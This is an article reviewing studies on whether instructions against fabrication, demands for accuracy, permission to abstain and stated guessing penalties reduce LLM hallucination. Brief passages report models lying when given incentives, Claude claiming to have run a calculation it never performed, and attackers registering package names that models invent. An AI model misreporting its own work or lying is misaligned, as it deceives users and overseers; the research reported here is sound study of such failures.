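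These models had to reply "True" or "False", so the truthful prompt could not make them abstain. They also had no reason to lie under the neutral prompt, so there was little dishonesty to remove. *Representations in Motion* (2026) gives models a reason to lie by assigning them roles such as a salesperson working for commission, but never tells them to deceive. It compares the internal states behind their lies and truthful answers with those under an instruction to be honest.

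### No signal

If a model has no internal sign of which answers are weak, an instruction can make it decline more questions but can't help it choose which ones to decline. Gemma 3 27B behaved almost this way in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. As the researchers pushed it from high confidence to low, the share of questions it attempted fell from 93% to 33.5%, but its accuracy on those questions rose only from 53.7% to 59.2%.

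In such a model, an instruction against fabrication should have much the same effect as random abstention in the 100-question example. The model should guess less often, but its accuracy on the questions it attempts should stay almost the same.

The signal may also be present for only some questions. Ferrando and colleagues found a clear split between known and unknown subjects, but they left out subjects about which a model knew one fact but not two. Their result is therefore weak evidence about half-familiar subjects, which many real questions are about.

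### A false signal

A model can also have a strong signal that is wrong. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. That recognition can suppress its default reply that it lacks information, and Claude then invents a plausible answer. The model that is highly confident that Sydney is the capital of Australia has a related problem, except that it has stored a false fact where Claude has no fact.

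Raising the confidence threshold does little to prevent the error in either case, because the wrong answer passes it too. A stricter instruction would first remove correct answers that have lower confidence. Such errors should persist despite the instruction and come with high stated confidence. Where the model has firmly learned something false, the same error should return when the question is repeated. These errors should also be more common for partly familiar subjects than for unknown ones. Correcting them requires a source that contradicts the model's answer, or further training.

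Some of the confabulations that Kim and colleagues still found after allowing their models to say "I don't know" may be of this kind.

### A signal that doesn't control the answer

The last possibility is that a model has an internal signal that a question can't be answered, but answers anyway. *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested three older models on questions that an accompanying passage might not answer. Even when a model made up an answer, a simple classifier trained on its internal activity could usually detect that the question was unanswerable.

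A hint in the prompt that the question might have no answer led the models to use information they already had, and they became much better at declining unanswerable questions. On questions taken from Google searches, the F1 score of Flan-T5 XXL, which combines how many unanswerable questions it identified with how often its refusals were justified, rose from 5.7 to 85.6. However, the models' scores on answerable questions fell by an average of about eight points.

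An instruction to admit ignorance can also fail with reasoning models. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five of these models math problems that could not be solved, for example because a necessary number was missing. They instructed the models to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information. The models did so for only 17% to 54% of the problems in a test set of 284.

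Models sometimes failed without fabricating an answer. One problem required the result of an undefined operation. A model repeatedly detected this, wrote "wait" and started again until it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the weakest of the five, reached the limit this way on 55% of the problems and gave an invented solution on 28%. This is the endless second-guessing that 4gravitons expects from instructions to make no mistakes, although the instruction here was to admit ignorance.

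Liu and colleagues interrupted the models during their reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where a model would otherwise have kept reasoning without making progress, it could say "I don't know". The researchers also trained a classifier on the models' internal activity. By the end of the reasoning, the classifier distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy for most models.

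The paper's title describes the models as erring "knowingly", which is somewhat stronger than this evidence supports. The researchers interrupted each model many times, so a single admission may have been a passing doubt. They also asked the models to explain why a problem was unanswerable, which reveals that it is. And a classifier can find information that the model never uses, as Slobodkin and colleagues point out about their own method.

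Whenever the classifier labeled a problem unsolvable, Liu and colleagues then inserted a reminder into the model's reasoning that information might be missing and that the model must not guess, and made it finish early. With this intervention, the models abstained on 61% to 78% of the unsolvable problems. Accuracy on solvable ones changed by between −2.5 and +0.7 points.

The reminder accounted for much of the gain. Without the early finish, it raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B's abstention rate from 17% to 43%. The early finish without the reminder raised the rate only to 26% and increased invented solutions. The models had already received a similar instruction at the start, so its timing may matter. But the reminder was also more forceful, and it conveyed that the classifier had flagged this particular problem as possibly faulty, which a standing system prompt cannot do.

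Reinforcement learning can also stop a model's answers from reflecting its internal signal of what is true. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines models that gave the same verdict on every question after such training. A classifier fitted before the training, and not updated since, could still detect the truth from their internal activity. The paper also cites evidence that fine-tuning can damage a model's ability to say "I don't know" even when the model still distinguishes answerable from unanswerable questions internally.

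If a model has a usable signal that doesn't control its answer, the right instruction should remove many false answers but few right ones. The size of the effect should depend heavily on the instruction's wording and timing, and further training should be able to strengthen the connection between the signal and the answer without teaching the model new facts. Testers can't distinguish this case from a missing signal with a single failed prompt, because the model keeps guessing in both. They have to try several wordings and check whether any of them raises accuracy on the questions the model still attempts.

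Instructions to check an answer have the same problem, because a model can write that it has checked without doing so. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, but they found no trace of one in its internal activity.

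## Orders not to invent and demands for accuracy

In 2025 Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested whether a one-line caution could stop language models from going along with made-up medical details. They wrote imaginary patient cases (300, according to Medical Economics, 2025) and put one invented medical term in each. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives two examples, a test called "serum neurostatin" and a symptom called "cardiac spiral sign". The researchers gave the cases to six models, first without extra guidance and then with the caution.

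Without the caution, the models elaborated on the invented term in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model, and confidently explained conditions and treatments that do not exist. The caution cut these errors "nearly in half", according to the senior author Eyal Klang in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a rough figure given without a margin of error. If that held for every model, error rates of about 25% to 41% would have remained.

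### What else the caution asked for

Besides an order not to invent, the caution included a reminder that information in the case might be inaccurate. According to HealthDay, it also included instructions to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty instead of speculating.

Each part of the caution could reduce errors. The reminder gives the model a reason to doubt the case, which it might otherwise lack, since people who ask about a medical test usually have a real one in mind. The instruction to use only validated information is the closest to "do not make things up". The request to acknowledge uncertainty gives the model something to write instead of an invented explanation, which Apple's "Do not hallucinate" did not. Omar and colleagues added all the parts at once, so their result can't show that the prohibition reduced the errors. Testing that would require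 running the same cases with each part on its own.

The reminder probably mattered a lot because the user supplied the falsehood in this test. When a model invents a court case on its own, the prompt contains no false premise to catch, so a warning about the user's information would do little to stop it.

The test also can't measure any harm from the caution. Every case contained an invented term, so a model that flagged every unfamiliar term as invented would have done very well. In a hospital, the same model might flag a rare but real disease as invented when a doctor asks about it. Measuring this would require cases with obscure real terms alongside the invented ones.

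A newer study led by Mount Sinai found an effect of similar size, but it measured how models responded to prepared clinical instructions, not whether they invented facts. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* that brief safety reminders reduced potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% across 20 models, and that 19 of the 20 improved. This suggests that a short reminder can change the behaviour of many models, not just the six that Omar and colleagues chose.

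### Ten demands for accuracy

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) wrote ten much plainer instructions that demand only accuracy, such as "Provide responses that are completely accurate and fact-based." They wanted to measure how often models given such an instruction still give wrong answers about facts they have learned.

The researchers first had to establish which questions each model could answer. They put quiz questions from TriviaQA and search questions from Natural Questions to three small open models, and collected six answers to each question. A question qualified if all six of a model's answers were right. For Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 15,829 quiz questions and 7,038 search questions qualified. The researchers then asked each model its qualifying questions again, with one of the ten instructions in front.

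They also tried other prompts, including a set that resembled everyday use. In another set, two students, Alice and Bob, take a hard test, and the model answers as Bob. He is the weaker student, only needs to pass, and does better by guessing than by leaving a question blank. The table gives the share of known questions that each model got wrong.

| Model and questions | Everyday prompts | Demands for accuracy | Bob only has to pass |
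|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, quiz | 3.7% | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, quiz | 5.2% | 5.3% | 6.2% |
| Mistral 7B, quiz | 4.9% | 4.9% | 6.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, search | 7.1% | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, search | 10.6% | 11.9% | 13.9% |
| Mistral 7B, search | 9.2% | 9.7% | 12.3% |

When told to be completely accurate, the models still got 4% to 12% of the facts wrong that they had just answered correctly six times in a row. Llama, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" after being instructed to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

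The study does not show that the instruction caused these errors. The models saw three sample questions with answers in the knowledge test but only one in the later test, and a model that answers correctly six times may still fail on the seventh. The study did not test the later format without the instruction. The everyday prompts are not a neutral baseline either, because at least one of them also asks for verifiable facts and forbids speculation.

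The comparison with Bob is more informative because his prompt asks only for a bare pass, while the other demands perfection. Even so, the error rates differ by only 0.3 to 2.7 points, and some of that difference may come from typing errors that the researchers deliberately put in Bob's prompt. The demand for perfection evidently had little influence on whether these models stated a known fact correctly.

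This result may understate the effect of the same words in a commercial chatbot. Judging by their names, the three models were base versions, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers also cut answers off after five tokens, so the models had no room to check anything.

Simhi and colleagues call such errors "dishonest" because the answer conflicts with the model's knowledge. But the experiment gave the models no reason to mislead anyone, so the errors are closer to slips of memory than to lies. They resemble the semantic illusions that Kim and colleagues describe, in which a model answers correctly under some wordings but not others.

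The researchers also checked that the models had the knowledge by pushing their internal activity in a direction associated with right answers. On quiz questions asked with a demand for accuracy, this corrected 17% to 20% of the errors on facts the models knew, but only 5% to 7% of those on facts they didn't know. So the models could produce some of the missing answers, though the written demand had not been enough to get them.

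### "Please" and "I order you"

Models in *HACK* also got different questions wrong under different prompts. Of the questions a model got wrong under at least one of any two kinds of prompt, it got only 29% to 47% wrong under both. Rewording a prompt therefore changed which questions the model got wrong more than it changed how many.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with stronger models. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, they tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. They asked each question 100 times with "Please answer the following question" and 100 times with "I order you to answer the following question". The share of correct answers differed by up to 60 percentage points on individual questions, in either direction, but the differences balanced out over the whole set.

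The researchers picked out the largest differences without correcting for comparing so many questions, which exaggerates the largest gaps. But with 100 runs for each wording, a gap of 60 points is far too large to be chance. If a user adds "be accurate" to a question the model has just got wrong and then gets the right answer, the words may really have helped with that question, but they may do equal harm to the next one.

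The experiment shows how misleading a trial on a few questions can be, but neither wording included a demand for accuracy, so it does not establish whether one would raise the average. Reliability was poor under every wording. When Meincke and colleagues counted a question as solved only if all 100 answers were right, scores in most conditions were barely better than random guessing.

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a later report from the same group, tested "You are a world-class expert" followed by a field such as physics or law, a phrase very like the opening of Marc Andreessen's prompt. The researchers used six models and ran each question 25 times per prompt, drawing on GPQA Diamond and 300 questions from a second test, MMLU-Pro. No expert role reliably raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert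 role, and there were nine significant losses.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception on MMLU-Pro. Calling it an engineering expert raised its accuracy by 8.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 14.8. But on GPQA Diamond, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 9.8 points when the prompt described it as a young child who sometimes mixes things up. With dozens of comparisons between roles and models, a few such gains can arise by chance, so neither is a good reason to tell a model it is an expert.

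### Requests for things that do not exist

A programmer may ask for help with a software package that was never published. The package is like the invented terms in the Mount Sinai study, except that the model answers with code, which someone may run. Attackers can register a package name that models tend to accept or invent, and anyone who then follows the model's instructions installs the attacker's program.

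For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that nobody can fulfil, some because they name a fictional package and others because they ask for something mathematically impossible. They added 91 solvable requests that differ from impossible ones by a small edit, and gave them all to 17 open models. The models wrote code with no real basis for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. For the other 15%, they responded sensibly without refusing, for example by correcting a misspelt package name.

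None of the study's prompts forbade invention, so it doesn't test whether such an order works. It does show that fabrication varies widely by model, from 23% of the impossible requests for MiniMax-M3 to 90% for CodeLlama 7B.

The framing of a request also seemed to matter. Dasu and colleagues gave each request one of ten framings. Models fabricated on 64% of the requests that asked for an example "for our internal docs", compared with 44% of those framed as a quick question and 43% of those from someone learning the programming language. The gap between the documentation framing and these two was 21 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 34). Requests that mentioned a deadline or a demanding tech lead had rates in between. Because each request appeared in only one framing, the documentation group may have contained harder requests. The order of the framings stayed the same after the researchers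 adjusted for the type of request, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

If the framing effect is real, a product could make a model fabricate more often even if its prompts never mention truth. For example, software that turns every ticket in a company's task list into a prompt would present all requests as approved, routine work. An order not to invent would then have to counteract that framing.

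Outcomes depended more on the request, which explained 34% of the variation, than on the model, which explained 15%. Models fabricated on 14% of requests with a misspelt package name, but on 94% of those with a correctly spelt name for a fictional JavaScript package. One such name, "dotenv-vault-lite", led 16 of the 17 models to fabricate. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest of them, supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip for the package.

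In 19% of the fabrications, the model wrote that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, then produced the code anyway. Such cases made up 29% of fabrications among the three models that fabricated least. They are the most promising cases for an instruction against fabrication, because the model has already flagged the problem.

In other settings, an instruction may have nothing left to improve. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models long texts and asked them about facts that were not in those texts. None of the 5,760 answers contained an invented fact. Adding "do not make anything up" could not lower the fabrication rate in such a setting, and a company that tested the instruction only there might wrongly credit it for a perfect score.

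### "Make no mistakes"

The phrase "make no mistakes" has become a joke about people who program by telling an AI what they want. Controlled tests of these exact words on current models are hard to find. The blogger 4gravitons expects the phrase to prompt both useful checks and second-guessing, but offers no measurements. In a reply to a reader, the blogger limits this prediction to models trained to act as AI assistants and expects the phrase to cause different problems in a raw language model.

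The closest evidence on current models comes from *Guessing Without Momentum* (Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), which tested an agent using a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In most of the serious errors the study examined, the model had already found a useful rule and then misread evidence in front of it. An order to be careful ought to prevent this kind of mistake.

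The researchers went back to five points where a game had gone wrong and sampled new replies. They left the prompt unchanged, added five sentences of advice to check, or added a note stating the fact the model had missed. They then counted how often the model's next step matched the one in a successful game.

With the general advice to check, 18 of 80 replies agreed, compared with 54 of 80 with the note that supplied the missing fact. With neither, the rate was about one in three if the five points are weighted equally, so the advice did not help and may have done slight harm. The batches were small, and the count treats any other good move as a failure. Still, the model could use the missing fact when given it, and the advice to check did not lead the model to find it.

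A model can be made to check more, but this may not help. After Aioanei and colleagues fine-tuned the model, it checked its rules far more often and wrote longer replies, but it completed fewer new levels within the same time limits. Two reasoning models in the code study had a similar problem. MiniMax-M3 reached its limit of 16,384 tokens without answering 28 of the 361 requests, eight of which were solvable. When the researchers raised the limit to 131,072 tokens, 23 of the 28 runs finished.

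The game study also shows how easily "make no mistakes" could get credit it doesn't deserve. The researchers restored four failed games to a chosen point and let the model continue ten times from each, without any help. It completed the level in 19 of the 40 attempts. If a programmer adds the phrase after a failure and then gets working code, the model may likewise have succeeded only because it tried again.

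### Fewer attempts, more checking or better selection

If an instruction reduces errors, the model may be attempting fewer questions because it is more cautious about all of them, reasoning for longer and catching mistakes before it answers, or getting better at choosing which answers to give. The 100-question example showed the difference between the first and third explanations but did not cover longer reasoning.

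A model that attempts fewer questions can easily seem more knowledgeable than it is. When Basil and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.6 of 25 runs per question, usually saying that it lacked the expertise. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* reports that a prompt inviting abstention eliminated fabrication in GPT-4o, but the model then declined 10% of the questions it could have answered.

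An early success of prompting may also have come partly from the model declining to answer. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans got their best result on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, by giving GPT-3 a "helpful" prompt. With this prompt, 58% of its answers were truthful. The prompt warned against common myths but also told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain.

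To account for longer reasoning, researchers have to record how much text the model generates or hold the amount fixed. *HACK* limits the model to five tokens, too few to check an answer. That makes it a fairly pure test of whether a demand for accuracy changes which answer comes first. But it counts every answer that differs from the expected one as an error, so it can't distinguish an admission of ignorance from an invented fact. Aioanei and colleagues compared continuations with and without a correction under equal token budgets, so a correction couldn't improve the results just by making the model reason for longer.

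A test can show whether a model has become better at choosing which questions to answer only if some of the questions are ones it should answer. The Mount Sinai cases include no such questions. The test by Kumaran and colleagues does, and there GPT-4o made fewer errors mainly because it attempted fewer questions.

Running the benchmark by Dasu and colleagues with and without a line such as "do not invent packages" could separate all three effects. In the original run, the models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests, which left plenty of room for such refusals to rise. If the line improved selection, the models would fabricate less on the impossible requests and still refuse almost none of the solvable ones. If it only made them more cautious, they would refuse more requests of both kinds. If it made them check more, their replies would use more tokens, and the reasoning models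 might reach their token limit more often.

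## Permission to say "I don't know" and stated penalties for guessing

Unlike a bare prohibition such as Apple's, the instruction "If you don't know, say so" gives a model an acceptable alternative to guessing. Anthropic lists such permission first among the basic strategies in its developer guide to reducing hallucinations. It writes that this "can drastically reduce false information" but gives no data. The guide's example prompt asks Claude to analyse a report on a company takeover, and to say that it doesn't have enough information if it is unsure or the report lacks something.

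In that example, Claude can search the report for the missing fact, just as the models Slobodkin and colleagues tested could search a passage, but a model that answers from memory has no text to search.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested four small open models, each saved at three stages of training, on 500 short factual questions to be answered from memory. Without any instruction, the 12 versions abstained on 4% of the questions on average. With the line "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'", they abstained on 55%.

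That is a large effect, but it doesn't show that the models were good at choosing which questions to leave unanswered. When Moon forbade abstention, they got about 47% of the questions right. If they had withheld 55 of every 100 answers at random, wrong answers would have dropped from 53 to about 24, and right answers from 47 to about 21. So Anthropic's claim could be true even of a model that can't tell which of its answers are false.

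### Questions that nobody could answer

Sometimes the right reply is "I don't know", no matter how much a model has learned. For example, nobody can work out how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer, along with others that it should answer.

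Some of the questions have no known answer, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Others rest on a false premise, ask for a personal opinion or concern facts that changed after the models' training. The rest leave out necessary information or are unclear about what the user wants. The researchers created more questions with missing information by taking existing maths and science problems and deleting everything before the final question.

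They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded. Their main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Qwen 2.5 32B had the highest average recall at 71%, followed by GPT-4o at 69%. Size made little difference, since Llama 3.1 scored 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion.

Models trained to reason at length did much worse. Recall was 43% for s1.1, which is based on Qwen 2.5 32B. Llama 3.3 70B had a recall of 66%, but a reasoning model based on it had only 46%. When s1.1 had more room to reason, it usually solved more of the answerable problems, but its recall stayed the same or fell. In some cases it invented the missing information and used it to solve the problem.

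Kirichenko and colleagues then tried a system prompt that went well beyond permission. Its instruction for questions with too little evidence to answer is "don't provide a guess and respond 'I don't know'". The model must also ask for clarification when a question is nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption. The prompt also includes the model's knowledge cutoff date and a statement that the model has no personal opinions to offer.

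With this prompt, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often on the unanswerable questions. The researchers plot the gain but don't state its size in the text. They report no significant loss of precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate.

Precision, the share of abstentions that are on unanswerable questions, can stay fairly stable even when needless abstentions rise sharply. For example, on a test with 100 unanswerable and 100 answerable questions, a prompt could raise abstentions from 65 to 85 on the unanswerable questions and from 3 to 8 on the answerable ones. Needless abstentions would more than double, but precision would fall only from 96% to 91%.

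The benchmark also classes abstention as appropriate or not based on the question, regardless of what the model knows. A model that declines an obscure but answerable question is marked down, even if it would have answered wrongly. The results therefore measure how well models recognize faulty questions more than how well they admit ignorance.

The scoring probably favoured the prompt somewhat. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. It counted caveats and answers that gave several perspectives as abstentions, so a prompt that only made replies more cautious could raise recall. The researchers also gave the judge the correct label for each question, which may have influenced its decisions in borderline cases.

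The system prompt also describes most of the situations that the benchmark tests. A developer who knows which faulty questions to expect can do the same, but a general instruction such as "say so if you don't know" will probably help less.

Kirichenko and colleagues consider the prompt useful in practice but unlikely to fix the models' lack of reasoning about uncertainty. However, they also found that the reasoning models often produced expressions of doubt while working on a problem and then gave a definite answer. The models seem to have a signal of uncertainty that doesn't control the answer, and an instruction can help most in such cases.

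However, the doubts were not very selective. When the judge could read the reasoning as well as the answer, it found more abstentions but with lower precision, particularly for s1.1. That model's developers had optimized it to write "Wait" and criticize its own work, so it expressed doubt about good questions too.

### "I will be imprisoned and fined"

An older study, *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (Madhusudhan, Madhusudhan and colleagues, 2024), combined permission with a warning. The researchers gave six models 2,900 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, academic subjects and Carnatic music, a classical tradition of southern India. Every question included the option "I Don't Know/None of the above". In half of the questions, the researchers had replaced the right answer with a wrong one, making this option correct.

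The researchers asked each question without a warning, with a warning and with an extreme warning. The ordinary warning described any wrong answer as having "extreme negative impacts" and told the model to choose the "I Don't Know" option at the slightest suspicion that it might not know. The extreme warning added, "I will be imprisoned and fined for creating a subpar QA system."

The table shows the effect of the ordinary warning on answers to 1,000 academic questions. The figures for answerable questions that went unanswered are calculated from the study's abstention rates.

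| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Answerable questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 26% → 39% | 2% → 3% | 77% → 75% |
| GPT-4 32K | 17% → 26% | 1% → 2% | 79% → 79% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 19% → 40% | 5% → 9% | 67% → 67% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13% → 46% | 4% → 17% | 59% → 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2% → 9% | 1% → 5% | 62% → 58% |
| Mistral 7B | 19% → 71% | 9% → 57% | 47% → 27% |

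Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefited more from the warnings. GPT-4 Turbo declined about 50% more unanswerable questions than before, while its accuracy fell by two points. Mistral 7B improved most on unanswerable questions, but its refusals of answerable questions rose almost as much, and it lost two fifths of its right answers. The larger models generally improved further with the extreme warning, while the smaller ones often did better with the ordinary one.

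Asking for step-by-step reasoning also made GPT-4 Turbo, which is not a reasoning model, better at abstaining. With both the ordinary warning and written reasoning, it declined 59% of the unanswerable academic questions and got 79% of the answerable ones right. In *AbstentionBench*, by contrast, models that developers had trained to reason were worse at abstaining.

These results are hard to interpret because "I Don't Know/None of the above" combines two different answers in one option. A model that is certain of the right answer and sees that it is missing will choose the same option as one that has no idea. Some of GPT-4 Turbo's gain may therefore come from knowing the answer rather than admitting ignorance. At least two of the published music questions also list the same wrong option twice, which could reveal that the researchers had altered them.

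No model followed the warning literally. A model that declined to answer at the slightest suspicion would almost never be wrong, but GPT-4 Turbo still chose a wrong answer for about 22% of the answerable questions and 61% of the unanswerable ones.

### Why models guess

A model that can say "I don't know" may still guess instead. In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trace this guessing to the two main stages of training. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts in that text, such as spellings, follow patterns that let the model work out cases it hasn't seen. Birthdays follow no pattern, so reading a million of them doesn't help anyone work out the next one.

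The preprint proves a lower limit on the resulting errors. Under simplifying assumptions, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The proof builds on Alan Turing's method of using the share of items that appear once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. If many facts appear only once, many others probably never appear at all, and a model that imitates the style of confident statements will invent dates for them.

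The limit applies to models whose probabilities match the training text, as those of freshly pretrained models roughly do. It doesn't make fabrication inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a fixed list of answers and a calculator and said "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI draws the same conclusion in a web article. No model will ever be 100% accurate, because some questions have no answer, but a model can decline to answer those.

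Later training could teach the model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model that always guesses when unsure therefore ranks higher than an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure.

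Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies from 1 to 10, but its grading guide suggests that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing fabrications. They compare models to students who bluff in exams, except that students later learn outside school that bluffing has bad consequences.

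This explains why developers might end up with models that guess, but a survey of benchmarks can't show how much the scoring influences training. Developers compete on many of the same leaderboards, yet their models' guessing rates in *AA-Omniscience* differ widely, so the incentive evidently leaves companies a good deal of choice.

### A price for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose changing how answers are scored and telling the model the new rule. Each question would come with a confidence threshold t between 0 and 1. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Some human exams have also penalized wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT.

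To see why the formula has this form, let p be the model's chance of being right. If it answers, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Abstaining scores zero, so answering is better only if this expression is positive. Multiplying by (1 − t) turns that condition into p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. With this penalty, answering is therefore better than abstaining exactly when the model's chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold.

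At t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The preprint prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model with a 60% chance of being right can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it should abstain. With an 80% chance, it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At t = 0.9, the penalty rises to 9 points, and a model with an 80% chance can expect −1 point if it answers.

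The effect on the 100-question example is considerable. The table scores the same three sets of answers under different thresholds.

| Threshold | Cost of an error | No instruction | Abstains mostly where it would be wrong | Abstains at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 54 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 | 38 | 14 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −60 | 6 | −42 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −300 | −90 | −210 |

A model that declined every question would score zero in each row. At t = 0.9, a model that abstains on 30 well-chosen questions still scores below zero, because its 16 remaining errors subtract 144 points. A model that follows the rule therefore has to abstain more as t rises. Without a stated threshold, a model has no information about whether a test rewards guessing or abstaining, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold in the prompt.

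*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) develops the argument further. Its newer wording gives one point for a right answer, t points for abstaining and none for an error. This leads to the same decisions as the earlier scoring, because multiplying the earlier scores of 1, 0 and −t/(1 − t) by (1 − t) and adding t gives 1, t and 0.

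The proposal concerns how researchers score tests and, through those scores, what developers reward in training. When an ordinary chatbot's prompt includes a penalty for guessing, nobody deducts points if the chatbot invents a citation. The stated penalty can work only if the model has learned to act on such rules.

### Do models obey the threshold?

Large models respond to a stated threshold, but not accurately. In the *Nature* study, as Moon summarizes it, four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than a model that always abstains. They still answered too many questions they were likely to get wrong.

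GPT-4o, by contrast, was too cautious in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. It abstained on 47% of the questions even at a threshold of 10%, although a blind guess among the four possible answers had a 25% chance of being right.

The smaller models in Moon's own experiments barely responded to the threshold. Moon used the *Nature* wording, which tells the model to abstain if its probability of being correct is below a given percentage. In some runs Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the share of questions on which the models abstained.

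| Models and prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 small models, rule only | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| The same, with the reply line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B, rule only | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| The same, with the reply line | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4, rule only | 6% | 17% | 16% | 14% |
| The same, with the reply line | 18% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

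At t = 0.75, the reply line raised the small models' average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the reply line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which multiplies the penalty for an error by nine, changed that rate by less than one point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly less. The small models could not abstain much more once they were above 90%, but Phi-4 could have, and its rate still changed by only three points.

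The decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure should also decline it when it needs to be 90% sure. With the rule alone, models failed to do this on 13.5% of the questions on average, and the worst model, a version of OLMo 3, failed on 40%.

The wording of the instruction affected abstention much more than the threshold did. At the same threshold of 0.75, the small models abstained on 24% of the questions when Moon described the penalty in points and on 35% when the rule explicitly listed "I don't know" as a reply. They abstained on only 10% when a shorter version just told them to abstain unless they were more than 75% sure. They abstained more often with the plain sentence of permission, which had no threshold or penalty, than with any of these.

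Wording also mattered in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues. For Gemma 3 27B, they chose a paraphrase in which abstaining meant asking an "oracle LLM for help", because with that wording Gemma abstained on every question at a threshold of 100%. But a prompt chosen for producing the most abstention won't necessarily make a model follow intermediate thresholds.

Moon reviews other experiments with similar results. In RiskEval, a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, models abstained at nearly the same rate as the stated penalty changed. Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models refused to answer more often as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would have maximized their scores. The models made better choices when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

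### Willingness is not enough

To follow a threshold t, a model needs to treat abstention as an acceptable reply, have a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compare that estimate with t. Permission to say "I don't know" helps only with the first.

Moon separately tested whether models could compare a given confidence estimate with a threshold. Each model saw one of its own answers, was told how likely it was to be correct, and decided whether to give it or abstain at a given threshold t. If an answer is 70% likely to be right, a model should give it at t = 0.5 and withhold it at t = 0.9. On Moon's scale, where exact obedience scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the 12 small models averaged 0.04.

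The scale heavily penalizes models that shift gradually from answering to abstaining, and two of the four model families weighted their own assessment of the answer about as heavily as the probability Moon supplied. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 scored much better, at 0.46 and 0.31. But when these models had to judge their own answers, their abstention hardly changed with the threshold, so being able to apply the rule to a supplied probability evidently didn't help them much when they weren't given one.

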